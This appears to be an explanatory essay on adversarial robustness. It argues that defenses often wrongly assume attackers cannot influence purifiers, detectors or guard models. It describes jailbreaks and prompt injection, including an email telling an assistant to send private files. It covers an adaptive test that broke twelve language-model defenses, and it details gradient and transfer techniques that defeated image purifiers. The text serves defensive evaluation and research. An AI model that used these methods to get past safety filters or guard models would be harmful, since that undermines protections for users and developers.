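# Hidden assumptions about which parts of a machine-learning pipeline attackers cannot influence

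## How an attacker can influence a component without touching it

A machine-learning pipeline is a chain of steps that turns an input into a prediction, text or an action. The central step is the target model, the classifier or language model that someone wants to protect. Developers who expect hostile inputs usually add other steps around it. A purifier cleans or reconstructs an input before the target model receives it. A detector labels the input as an attack or benign. A guard model is a separate language model that judges prompts or responses and can block them. Each of these steps is a component with its own inputs and output.

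Many defenses assume that the attacker cannot influence one of these components. For example, a defense may treat a paraphrase of the attacker's prompt as safe because the developer's own software produced it. This assumption is sometimes true, but it is often false because the component works from something the attacker chose.

### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) described the effect in deep networks and called the altered inputs indistinguishable from regular ones. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label it a gibbon with high confidence, as *Adversarial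 Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the classifier's scale, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The attacker starts from an original image x₀ and submits x = x₀ + δ, where δ is the perturbation. The usual limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The attack succeeds if the classifier no longer gives the true label y.

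Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a model scores an image by a weighted sum of its n pixel values. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image 224 pixels on a side holds about 150,000 values, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, say, the score rises by more than 10. Random noise of the same size does very little, because its expected contribution is zero. The attacker's power comes from choosing the direction of each change, so a component that leaves them that choice still leaves them considerable influence.

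The other two attacks concern language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse. For example, someone who wants instructions for making a dangerous substance might present the request as research for a thriller. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party. A user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, which includes a stranger's message telling the assistant to send private files to an outside address. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say that a jailbreak defeats the model designer's intent, while an injection defeats the user's. Neither attack has a natural counterpart to ε, because a jailbreaker can type anything and an injector can put anything into the one email or web page they control.

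### What independence would mean

Write a component as z = g(x, r, s). Here x is whatever the attacker submits, r is any randomness the component uses, s is any secret it holds, and z is its output. The component is attacker-independent if z has the same distribution for every x the attacker may choose:

P(g(x, r, s) = z) = P(g(x′, r, s) = z), for every permitted x and x′ and every value z.

The idea comes from computer security, where it is called noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) models a computer system as a machine that takes commands from users, changes its state and shows each user some output. Group A does not interfere with group B if nothing A does affects what B sees. Formally, for every possible sequence of commands, B must see the same output as it would if all of A's commands were removed.

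One of their examples shows how demanding this standard is. Suppose the commands that create, write, modify or delete a certain file do not interfere with some user. Then no use of those commands can change what that user reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will keep reporting to that user that it does not exist, even after someone creates it.

Goguen and Meseguer assumed deterministic systems, but many components in a machine-learning pipeline are random. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) restated noninterference with probabilities, requiring that learning the protected inputs, in addition to what one already knows, not change the probability of any visible output. The definition of attacker-independence does the same for a single component. McLean also warned that two things can be statistically linked without one influencing the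 other. If a system must copy every value into an audit file before writing it to an ordinary file, the two files will agree, though the audit file has no effect on the ordinary one. Comparing outputs across different choices of x avoids this mistake because the attacker sets x, so any resulting change is an effect of x.

The probabilities in the definition must be conditional on what the attacker already knows. Suppose s is a secret random bit, x is a bit the attacker submits, and z is 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise. To an attacker who knows nothing about s, z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever x they pick, so z is attacker-independent on the first query. But after seeing one output they can work out s, and from then on they can set z to whatever they like. Drawing a new random s after the attacker commits to each x would keep z attacker-independent.

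Whether a claim of attacker-independence is true also depends on which quantity it describes. When a defense adds random noise to the attacker's image x, the noise can be independent of the attacker, but the noisy image that the target model receives is not, because it still contains x. The result of processing an independent quantity stays independent only if no step combines it with the attacker's input.

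### Write, influence, predict, observe

Proposals for defenses tend not to distinguish between an attacker's ability to write component z, influence it, predict it, and observe it. An attacker may have some of these abilities but not others.

An attacker directly controls a component when they write its data themselves, as a user writes a prompt or a stranger writes an email. Attackers normally don't have this control over purifiers, detectors and guard models, which is why these components seem safe to rely on.

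An attacker has indirect influence over z when they can change it by changing something the component works from. They have this influence over every component that fails the definition above. Image quilting, for example, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. Its output contains none of the attacker's pixels, but the picture the attacker submits determines which patches are selected. In backtranslation, a language model guesses the prompt from the target model's response. The attacker wrote neither the response nor the guessed prompt, but the attacker's original prompt shaped both.

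*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes an older example with the same structure, a device that encrypts network messages. Plaintext arrives on one side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, the header goes through a bypass because the network has to read it, and the two are rejoined on the way out. The incoming side has no direct connection to the outgoing side but necessarily affects it. A sensible policy for the device therefore has to allow this influence and specify which components it must pass through. Rushby notes that specifying what those components must do is a separate problem. For a purifier or a paraphraser, specifying this is most of the work.

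If a component is deterministic and its code is public, an attacker can predict its outputs by running a copy, and can try a million inputs before sending one to the real system. Randomness makes any single output harder to predict, but the attacker may still know the distribution and can look for inputs that do well on average. An attacker can also predict things they can't influence by typing, such as the date in a chatbot's hidden instructions.

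Observation is what the attacker learns about a component after each attempt. An attacker who sees a detector's confidence score can tell whether the latest attempt was better or worse than the one before. A bare refusal gives only one bit, and even a component with a hidden output may reveal something through the system's final answer. Seeing a component's output does no harm if the attacker cannot change it, but an attacker who can do both can search for an input that produces the output they want.

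Very little follows from the fact that an attacker did not write a component, which is true of many components, because the attacker may still be able to influence it. A component that is open to influence can still be useful, and full independence is often the wrong requirement. For example, a detector whose verdict had the same distribution for every input would detect nothing, and a paraphraser that ignored the prompt would not be paraphrasing.

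A component that the attacker can influence only through its inputs can still limit which outputs the attacker can cause. For example, if a step reads a free-text message and passes on one of ten fixed codes, the attacker may be able to choose the code but cannot produce any other output, so the attack fails if all ten are harmless. A paraphraser limits the outputs much less. It may well destroy an odd string of characters that disrupted the target model, but a harmful request in ordinary prose can survive because paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning. In both cases, the defender has to show that the outputs the attacker can still cause are safe, or that each permitted input has at most a very small chance of producing an unsafe one. Showing this only for the inputs someone happened to try is much easier but provides much weaker evidence.

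### What a 1% failure rate means over many attempts

An attack that succeeds "very rarely" can still be a threat, because attackers can try again. If a rewriting step spoils an attack 99 times out of 100, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) is 1% in a test with one attempt per attack. But over 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. To keep it down to 5% over 300 attempts, the step would have to let through only about one attempt in 5,800.

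This calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. A deterministic rewriter returns the same text for the same prompt, so sending one prompt 300 times amounts to a single attempt. A rewriter that draws fresh randomness each time is harder to predict, but it also makes repetition worthwhile because the same prompt can produce a different result. Failures may also cluster on particular prompts. If one prompt in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but an attacker who finds the prompt that works can reuse it and succeed every time.

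Attackers who can observe results also improve as they go, so their chance of success can rise above 1% on later attempts. A limit on attempts does help the defender, since ten independent tries at 1% give the attacker just under a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. But that protection depends on the limit, which works only while the attacker cannot open another account.

### Testing with an informed attacker

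Any claim that a defense works needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can observe and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could prove the claim false. Both that paper and the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divide threat models into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The common labels for an attacker's knowledge are white-box (knows everything about the system), grey-box (knows part of it) and black-box (can only query it).

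Kerckhoffs's principle is the traditional answer to how much a defender should assume an attacker knows. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its method, as long as the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning, arguing that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, even if the attacker can only send queries. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying. Random values drawn fresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

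A static attack is a fixed set of attack inputs made without regard to the defense being tested, such as a published collection of old jailbreak prompts. An adaptive attack is designed against a specific defense after that defense is fully specified. Carlini and colleagues consider resisting static attacks a bare minimum and see no justification for studying an attacker unaware of the defense. Attacks labeled "adaptive" may still not be adapted to the defense being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that tests with adaptive attacks had gone from nearly absent among image defenses in 2017 to nearly universal three years later, but that researchers commonly reused an attack built to break an earlier defense.

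The standard attack on images is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The attacker picks a loss L(x, y) that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the true label y, starts at a random point within ε of the original image, and repeats the update x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))). The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel. Each update takes a step of size α in that direction, and Proj moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The final losses were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that other gradient-based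 attacks would not do much better. The share of altered images that the classifier still gets right is its robust accuracy. However, the attack needs a usable gradient, and a component that rounds values or picks patches from a library may not supply one. The attack then stalls even though the attacker has as much influence over the output as before, and a careless evaluator will record the stall as robustness.

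### An adaptive test of twelve language-model defenses

Attackers have no tool for language models as dependable as projected gradient descent, because text comes in discrete tokens and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, therefore built their October 2025 study (also presented at USENIX Security 2026) around a general search procedure that they could adapt to each defense. They chose twelve published defenses of four types. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the target model against known attacks, some use a separate filter, and some rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks.

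| Type | Defense | Benchmark | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Search, people |
| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning, gradients |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | StruQ | Alpaca | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | Search, people |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | AgentDojo | Search, people |
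| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | Reinforcement learning |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | AgentDojo | Search, people |

HarmBench is a set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. AgentDojo gives a model simulated office work, with tools such as email and chat, and injects text into the data the model reads.

The study defines three levels of access. A white-box attacker has access to the model's parameters, internal states and gradients. A black-box attacker with access to scores can send any input and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. A black-box attacker with generation access sees only the final text. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power at every level because they want to know whether a defense holds at all, and they would not consider a defense robust if a cluster of processors could break it in a day.

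Every attack repeats the same loop of proposing candidate inputs, scoring them against the defended system, selecting the promising ones, and updating the method of proposing. The four versions differ in who or what proposes the inputs.

- **Gradients.** This version uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an existing method that estimates which token swaps would help. In its original form it needs 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune a suffix of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable and used this one only on RPO.
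- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It does so in 32 separate sessions for each test case, and training then adjusts its weights toward whatever scored well. The attacking model also receives the description of the defense from the paper that proposed it.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model grades each result from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. The budget is 800 queries per scenario. At that number, the 1% rewriting step from the earlier example would fail with near certainty.
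- **People.** More than 500 participants took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and shorter successful attacks earned more points.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense and mostly kept the benchmark from that defense's own paper, so success rates are not comparable across defenses. The contestants did not know that a defense might be in place. They adapted to what they could observe, which is less than the full knowledge attackers are assumed to have under Kerckhoffs's principle.

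The search experiments also left out all defenses in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, the attack was certain to fail against these defenses because the injected text could not affect the plan.

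## Cleaning and reconstructing images before classification

An adversarial perturbation is small and looks much like noise, so an obvious defense is to remove it before classification. A purifier g cleans the submitted image x and passes the result, g(x), to the target model f. Developers can add a purifier to a classifier already in use, usually without retraining the classifier. Researchers proposed a series of purifiers in 2017 and 2018 and reported that they undid most known attacks. Each proposal assumed that attackers could not influence some part of the cleaning. Adaptive attacks soon defeated all the purifiers described here, though in one case only partly at first.

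### Rebuilding a picture from clean patches

Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from clean patches, makes the boldest of these assumptions. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) built a bank of 1,000,000 small patches cut from the clean training photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They wrote that the rebuilt picture "only consists of pixels that were not modified by the adversary".

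That is correct as a statement about pixels. The trouble appears when one follows a single patch through the process:

1. The purifier takes a patch p, 5 pixels by 5, from the submitted image. With three colour channels, p is a list of 75 numbers, and the attacker can alter all of them.
2. It measures the distance from p to the patches in the bank and lists the K nearest. Guo and colleagues used K = 1 in some experiments and K = 10 in others.
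3. It picks one patch from the list at random and places it in the new image.
4. Where neighbouring patches overlap, it chooses a seam that hides the join.

The attacker's numbers enter at step 2. Suppose a is the nearest patch in the bank and b is the runner-up. The lead of a over b is D = ‖p − b‖² − ‖p − a‖². If the attacker adds δ to p, the lead becomes D − 2δ·(b − a). Moving each of the 75 values by ε in the direction of b therefore cuts the lead by 2ε‖b − a‖₁, where ‖b − a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two patches. The attacker can switch the choice from a to b whenever

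ε > D / (2‖b − a‖₁).

This threshold can be very low. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square difference per value is 0.040 between p and a and 0.045 between p and b, and that a and b differ by 0.05 per value on average. Then D is about 0.032 and ‖b − a‖₁ is 3.75, so a change of 0.0043 is enough. This is slightly more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

An image 224 pixels on a side holds about 2,000 such patches even without overlaps. An attacker who can switch between two candidates at only 100 of those places can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) rebuilt pictures, all made entirely of clean pixels. Setting K = 10 makes the purifier pick at random from ten candidates, but the attacker's patch still determines which ten. The attacker cannot influence what is in the bank but can influence how the purifier arranges it, which is unavoidable because a quilted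 picture of a dog has to look like the dog in the submitted image.

Guo and colleagues also proposed total variation minimization, which drops about half the pixels at random and fills in the simplest picture that fits the rest. The method chooses the picture z that minimises the mismatch on the kept pixels plus λ·TV(z), where TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of z. The attacker's influence is easier to see here, because the purifier fits its picture to pixels the attacker supplied.

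In their tests, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier's weights but no knowledge of the transformation. After they retrained the classifier on quilted images, it got about 70% of clean images right, and 64% to 66% of attack images computed against an ordinary classifier. When they computed the attacks against the retrained classifier, accuracy fell to between 31% and 40%, even though these attacks still ignored the quilting step. They expected an attack that included the quilting to be hard, because choosing a patch from a bank is not differentiable and is partly random, but making an attack harder to find does not reduce the attacker's influence over the output.

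### Attacking through a step that has no gradient

Gradient attacks such as projected gradient descent need to know how the loss changes with each input pixel. With a purifier in front of the classifier, the chain rule gives

∇ₓL(f(g(x))) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u)), evaluated at u = g(x),

where the matrix J(x) records how much each output pixel of the purifier moves when each input pixel moves. The quilted picture does not change at all until some patch choice flips, and then it jumps. J is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker computes a gradient of zero.

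Rounding shows the same effect in a single pixel. Guo and colleagues also tested a purifier that cuts each colour channel to 3 bits, or eight levels, at 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on. A pixel at 0.49 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. Nudging it to 0.495 doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero. Nudging it to 0.51, a change of only 0.02, raises the output by 0.14 to 4/7, or about 0.57. Over larger changes, the output rises on average at the same rate as the input, and an attacker can use that trend.

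Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this observation into a general attack, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A purifier has to leave clean pictures recognisable, so g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of x with respect to itself is the identity matrix, so they put the identity in place of J:

∇ₓL(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u)), evaluated at u = g(x).

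At each step, the attacker runs the real purifier on the current image, runs the classifier on the result, and works out which changes to the *purified* image would raise the loss. They then make those changes to the *submitted* image, bring it back within the permitted distance of the original, and repeat. The direction of each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

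The identity is a reasonable stand-in for g only when g's output resembles its input. Otherwise the attacker needs another smooth function h that approximates g. One defense, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. This output has a different shape from the input, so the identity can't be used. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each abrupt switch from zero to one with a gradual ramp. The defense's inventors had designed an attack that left accuracy at 50%, and BPDA reduced it to 0% at the same ε of 0.031.

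The substitution applies only when computing the gradient. If attackers also use the stand-in in the forward pass, they optimise against a different pipeline from the one they are attacking. Athalye and colleagues found that this made the attack far weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend, a purifier described below.

BPDA is not guaranteed to find an attack, and a failure may only mean that the stand-in was poor. A success is conclusive, because the real classifier has misclassified an image that went through the real purifier. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) measured how much the quality of the stand-in matters. They rebuilt a defense that applies a random series of image transformations and attacked it with three sources of gradients. The classifier got 88% of unattacked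 images right.

| Source of gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Mostly small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations | 52% |
| The identity for every transformation | 36% |
| True gradients where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25% |

The trained imitations did worse than the crude identity approximation. One likely reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not represent a crop, which moves parts of a picture much further. Another is that several transformations run in sequence, and one bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain. The defense's inventors had tested it with imitation networks, and so overestimated its robustness.

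The identity worked well enough against quilting and total variation minimization. Because both purifiers are random, Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws. They first reproduced the reported accuracy of over 60% for the strongest defense. Their attack then reduced it to 0%, and the classifier always gave the wrong label they had picked at random in advance. The Euclidean length of the perturbations was about 1% of the image's, the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

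These results are for an attacker who knows the quilting process completely. The inventors told Athalye and colleagues that the defense might be stronger against an attacker who does not. This is plausible, because an attacker without the patch bank has to guess where the choice of patch changes. But the defense would then depend on keeping the bank secret, and the patches' clean pixels would add little protection.

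### Purifiers that the attacker can copy

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. One trained on ordinary images reconstructs similar images well and unusual ones badly. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses this property both to reject images and to clean the ones it accepts. Its detectors reject an image x if the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖ is above a threshold, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output. For harder images, it adds detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x and ae(x) and reject the image if they differ too much. Images that pass go to another autoencoder, called the reformer, and the classifier receives its reconstruction.

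The detectors catch strong perturbations, which move an image far from ordinary ones, and reconstruction often removes the weak perturbations that the detectors miss. Meng and Chen tested MagNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Against attacks computed on the unprotected classifier, MagNet handled at least 92% of images correctly on MNIST and at least 76% on CIFAR-10.

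Meng and Chen pointed out that a purifier and a classifier together form a new classifier, which an attacker who knows all its parameters can attack like any other. When they ran such a white-box attack on the reformer, it succeeded every time. They therefore proposed training many autoencoders and picking one at random for each use, by analogy with a cryptographic key. This defense assumed that the choice of autoencoder was out of the attacker's reach.

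They tested this with eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, using only the reformers because the existing attack could not also handle detectors. Accuracy was about 81%. Each attack was computed against one autoencoder, and accuracy was near 0% if MagNet happened to pick that one and about 92.5% if it picked any of the other seven. The overall accuracy was therefore seven-eighths of 92.5%, or 81%. The test measured how often the attacker guessed the right autoencoder, and the attacker never tried to fool several at once.

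Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did try. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, without access to the 16 that the defender would use, and searched for a single image x′ that worked against all of theirs:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ (classifier loss through reformer j) + d · Σⱼ (alarm from detector j).

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the classifier favours the attacker's chosen label after each reconstruction, and the third falls as each detector's score drops to its threshold. To leave a margin for error, the researchers set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, while the defender's rejected 0.1%. Against the defender's autoencoders, the finished images succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

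The attack relies on transferability, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool others trained for the same task. The attacker did not need to know which autoencoder MagNet picked at random or what its secret weights were, because autoencoders trained on the same data for the same task behave alike.

Carlini and Wagner also examined APE-GAN, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. In most GANs the generator starts from random numbers. In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) instead gave the generator an attack image and trained it to return the clean original. They penalized it for pixel differences between the two and for results that the discriminator could tell from a clean image.

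The training images all came from the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The generator still handled images from other attacks well. In one test on MNIST, the error rate fell from 100% to 1.5%. But Shen and colleagues computed their attacks against the target model and then passed the images through the generator, so their white-box attacker, who knew everything about the classifier, did not take the generator into account.

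APE-GAN's generator is an ordinary neural network with ordinary gradients, so Carlini and Wagner could run an existing attack on the generator and classifier together. It succeeded on every image. The attack images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, while the generator's reconstructions of them were 5.8 away, so the generator had made the images less like the originals. It darkened faint lines that the attacker had added, which means the attacker indirectly used the defender's own software to do part of the damage.

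The purifiers did force attackers to make somewhat larger changes. Carlini and Wagner measured the average size of a successful perturbation with and without each one, as a Euclidean distance:

| Purifier | Images | Without purifier | With purifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
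| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

A distance of 0.45, spread evenly across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about two brightness levels out of 256.

### Moving an image towards likelier ones

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) purifies images by search, based on the hypothesis that attack images are improbable. It uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns every image a probability by predicting each pixel value from those before it. Attack images typically got much lower probabilities than clean ones. PixelDefend therefore goes through the image value by value and replaces each with the most likely value within 16 brightness levels of the submitted one. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8 levels (ε = 0.031), this raised a standard classifier's accuracy against the strongest attack from 0% to 46%.

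Song and colleagues thought it would be hard to attack the purifier and classifier together. One reason was that the purifier runs thousands of predictions in sequence, and a gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through them. When they tried such an attack, it took about ten hours for 100 images and returned the originals unchanged.

The PixelDefend paper also argued that because the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately and share no parameters, changes that make an image more likely should be largely unrelated to changes that make the classifier wrong. This may well be true of a typical change, but an attacker can adjust 3,072 values to find an exception. The attacker also doesn't need to make the image more likely. The change only has to survive purification, and PixelDefend centres the permitted range for each value on the number the attacker chose.

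That limit of 16 levels also keeps the output close to the input, which is the condition for using the identity in BPDA. Athalye and colleagues ran PixelDefend forwards as designed but skipped it when computing gradients, which reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. They also combined PixelDefend with a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attack images with their correct labels, and found that PixelDefend made the classifier no more robust.

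### Attack images that a perfect purifier would keep

Defense-GAN puts much tighter limits on what the classifier can receive. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images, so that its generator G turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic picture. To purify x, their software searches for the picture that comes closest to it:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖².

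The classifier then receives G(z*). Every pixel comes from the generator, and the attacker can influence only which generated image the search selects. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points.

Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to lie close to the generator's range, the set of all images it can produce, and attack images to lie further away. Projecting an attack image onto that range should then remove the perturbation. They also thought an attacker would struggle to compute gradients back through 200 steps of optimisation. In their white-box tests on MNIST, accuracy stayed between 92% and 99% across four classifiers, even though the attacker knew the random starting points. Athalye and colleagues took these results as a warning sign of misleading gradients, because one attack mostly failed despite having no limit on the size of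 its changes.

Their main objection to Defense-GAN does not depend on gradients. Suppose an attacker finds a z′ for which the image x′ = G(z′) looks almost the same as the original but gets the wrong label. Defense-GAN cleans an input by replacing it with the closest image in the generator's range. Since x′ is already in that range, a perfect projection returns it unchanged, and the classifier mislabels it.

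The argument works only if such pictures exist, so Athalye and colleagues looked for them. They searched over z directly, minimising ‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z)), where ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. This avoids the 200-step search, since the gradient passes through the generator only once. They found a suitable picture for every image they tried, in under a minute each. The average distortion was 0.0027 on their scale, compared with 0.0019 for attacks on the unprotected classifier. A GAN is trained to produce images that look like digits, and this training doesn't exclude digits that a particular classifier misreads.

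However, these pictures did not defeat Defense-GAN as built. Its imperfect search stops at a picture near x′ instead of at x′ itself, and that difference was enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the real system and succeeded only 45% of the time, leaving accuracy at 55%. Of the purifiers they attacked, this was the only one they could not defeat outright.

Defense-GAN therefore owed its protection to the inaccuracy of its projection. Samangouei and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they raised the number of search steps from 400 to 1,600. Accuracy on clean MNIST images rose from 98.7% to 99.6%, but accuracy under one attack fell from 93% to 91%. They suggested that a longer search reproduces some of the adversarial noise. A developer who tried to improve the purifier by lengthening the search could therefore weaken the defense.

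In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap. They too searched among the generator's own pictures, but they looked for ones that the classifier would still get wrong after random noise of a fixed size was added. Such a picture can also remain misclassified after an imprecise search displaces it. With distortion limited to the level in the earlier attack, accuracy fell from 55% to 3%, or to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had originally recommended. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the first, more favourable results, describing Defense-GAN as consistently effective against different attack methods.

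If a perfect purifier would pass these pictures on, the classifier has to label them correctly. Jalal and colleagues also used their search to improve the classifier. They generated pairs of similar pictures that it classified differently and added them to its adversarial training. On MNIST, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.5, robust accuracy rose to 96.3%, from 91.9% for the best earlier method.

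## Purifying images with diffusion models

The purifiers of 2017 and 2018 had fairly crude models of what clean images look like. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, model clean images much better, and in 2022 Nie and colleagues used one to build a purifier called DiffPure. With DiffPure, a classifier correctly labeled about 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images and, in the team's own white-box tests, about 71% of attack images. Later evaluations have lowered the second figure several times.

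### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure handles an image x in three steps:

1. It adds random noise, producing x_t = √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε. Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noising goes on. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs 100 of the model's 1,000 noising steps.
2. A neural network trained on clean images estimates the noise in the current picture. The purifier removes a little of it, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches a clean-looking picture.
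3. The classifier labels the result.

With the usual settings, the noise after 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. An attacker limited to ε = 8/255 can change a pixel value by at most 0.063 on that scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

The defense assumes that the added noise hides the perturbation, so that the output follows the distribution of clean images whatever the attacker submitted. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that this requires noisy attack images to have much the same distribution as noisy clean ones, and often they do not.

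The attacker coordinates changes to 3,072 values. If every value changes by the maximum allowed, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 3.5, or 3.3 after the scaling in step 1. The noise points in a random direction, so its typical size along the attacker's chosen direction is only 0.32. The perturbation is about ten times as large as the noise in that direction, so it is still present when denoising starts.

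Even a perfect denoiser would leave the attacker some influence. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a result from Xiao and colleagues, who showed that an ideal diffusion purifier returns a picture u with probability proportional to

p(u) · exp(−ᾱ‖u − x‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ))).

The first factor, p(u), is how common u is among clean images, and the attacker cannot change it. The second factor is larger for images close to x, the input the attacker chose. The purifier therefore samples a plausible image from a region the attacker selects, and the defense works only if the classifier correctly labels nearly all the likely images in that region.

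### Getting usable gradients

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles to attacking such a purifier. The denoising steps form a chain of thousands of network layers, and a gradient can vanish or explode as it passes back through them. Ordinary backpropagation also stores intermediate values for every layer, so an earlier implementation ran out of memory before reaching 30 steps. Finally, each run draws different noise, so the gradient varies between runs.

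BPDA avoids all this by skipping the purifier when it computes gradients, but it works poorly against diffusion purifiers. When Li and colleagues tried it on DiffPure, accuracy stayed at 81.40%.

Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards instead of storing every step. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives an example from SODEF, a defense that does not use diffusion. Under attacks with adjoint gradients, SODEF appeared to raise a classifier's accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%. With gradients computed directly, accuracy was 49.28%, slightly worse than without the defense.

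Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure by backpropagating through a shorter version of its diffusion process, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They used the resulting gradients in projected gradient descent, averaging over 20 noise draws per update. Their attack reduced accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 63.60% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

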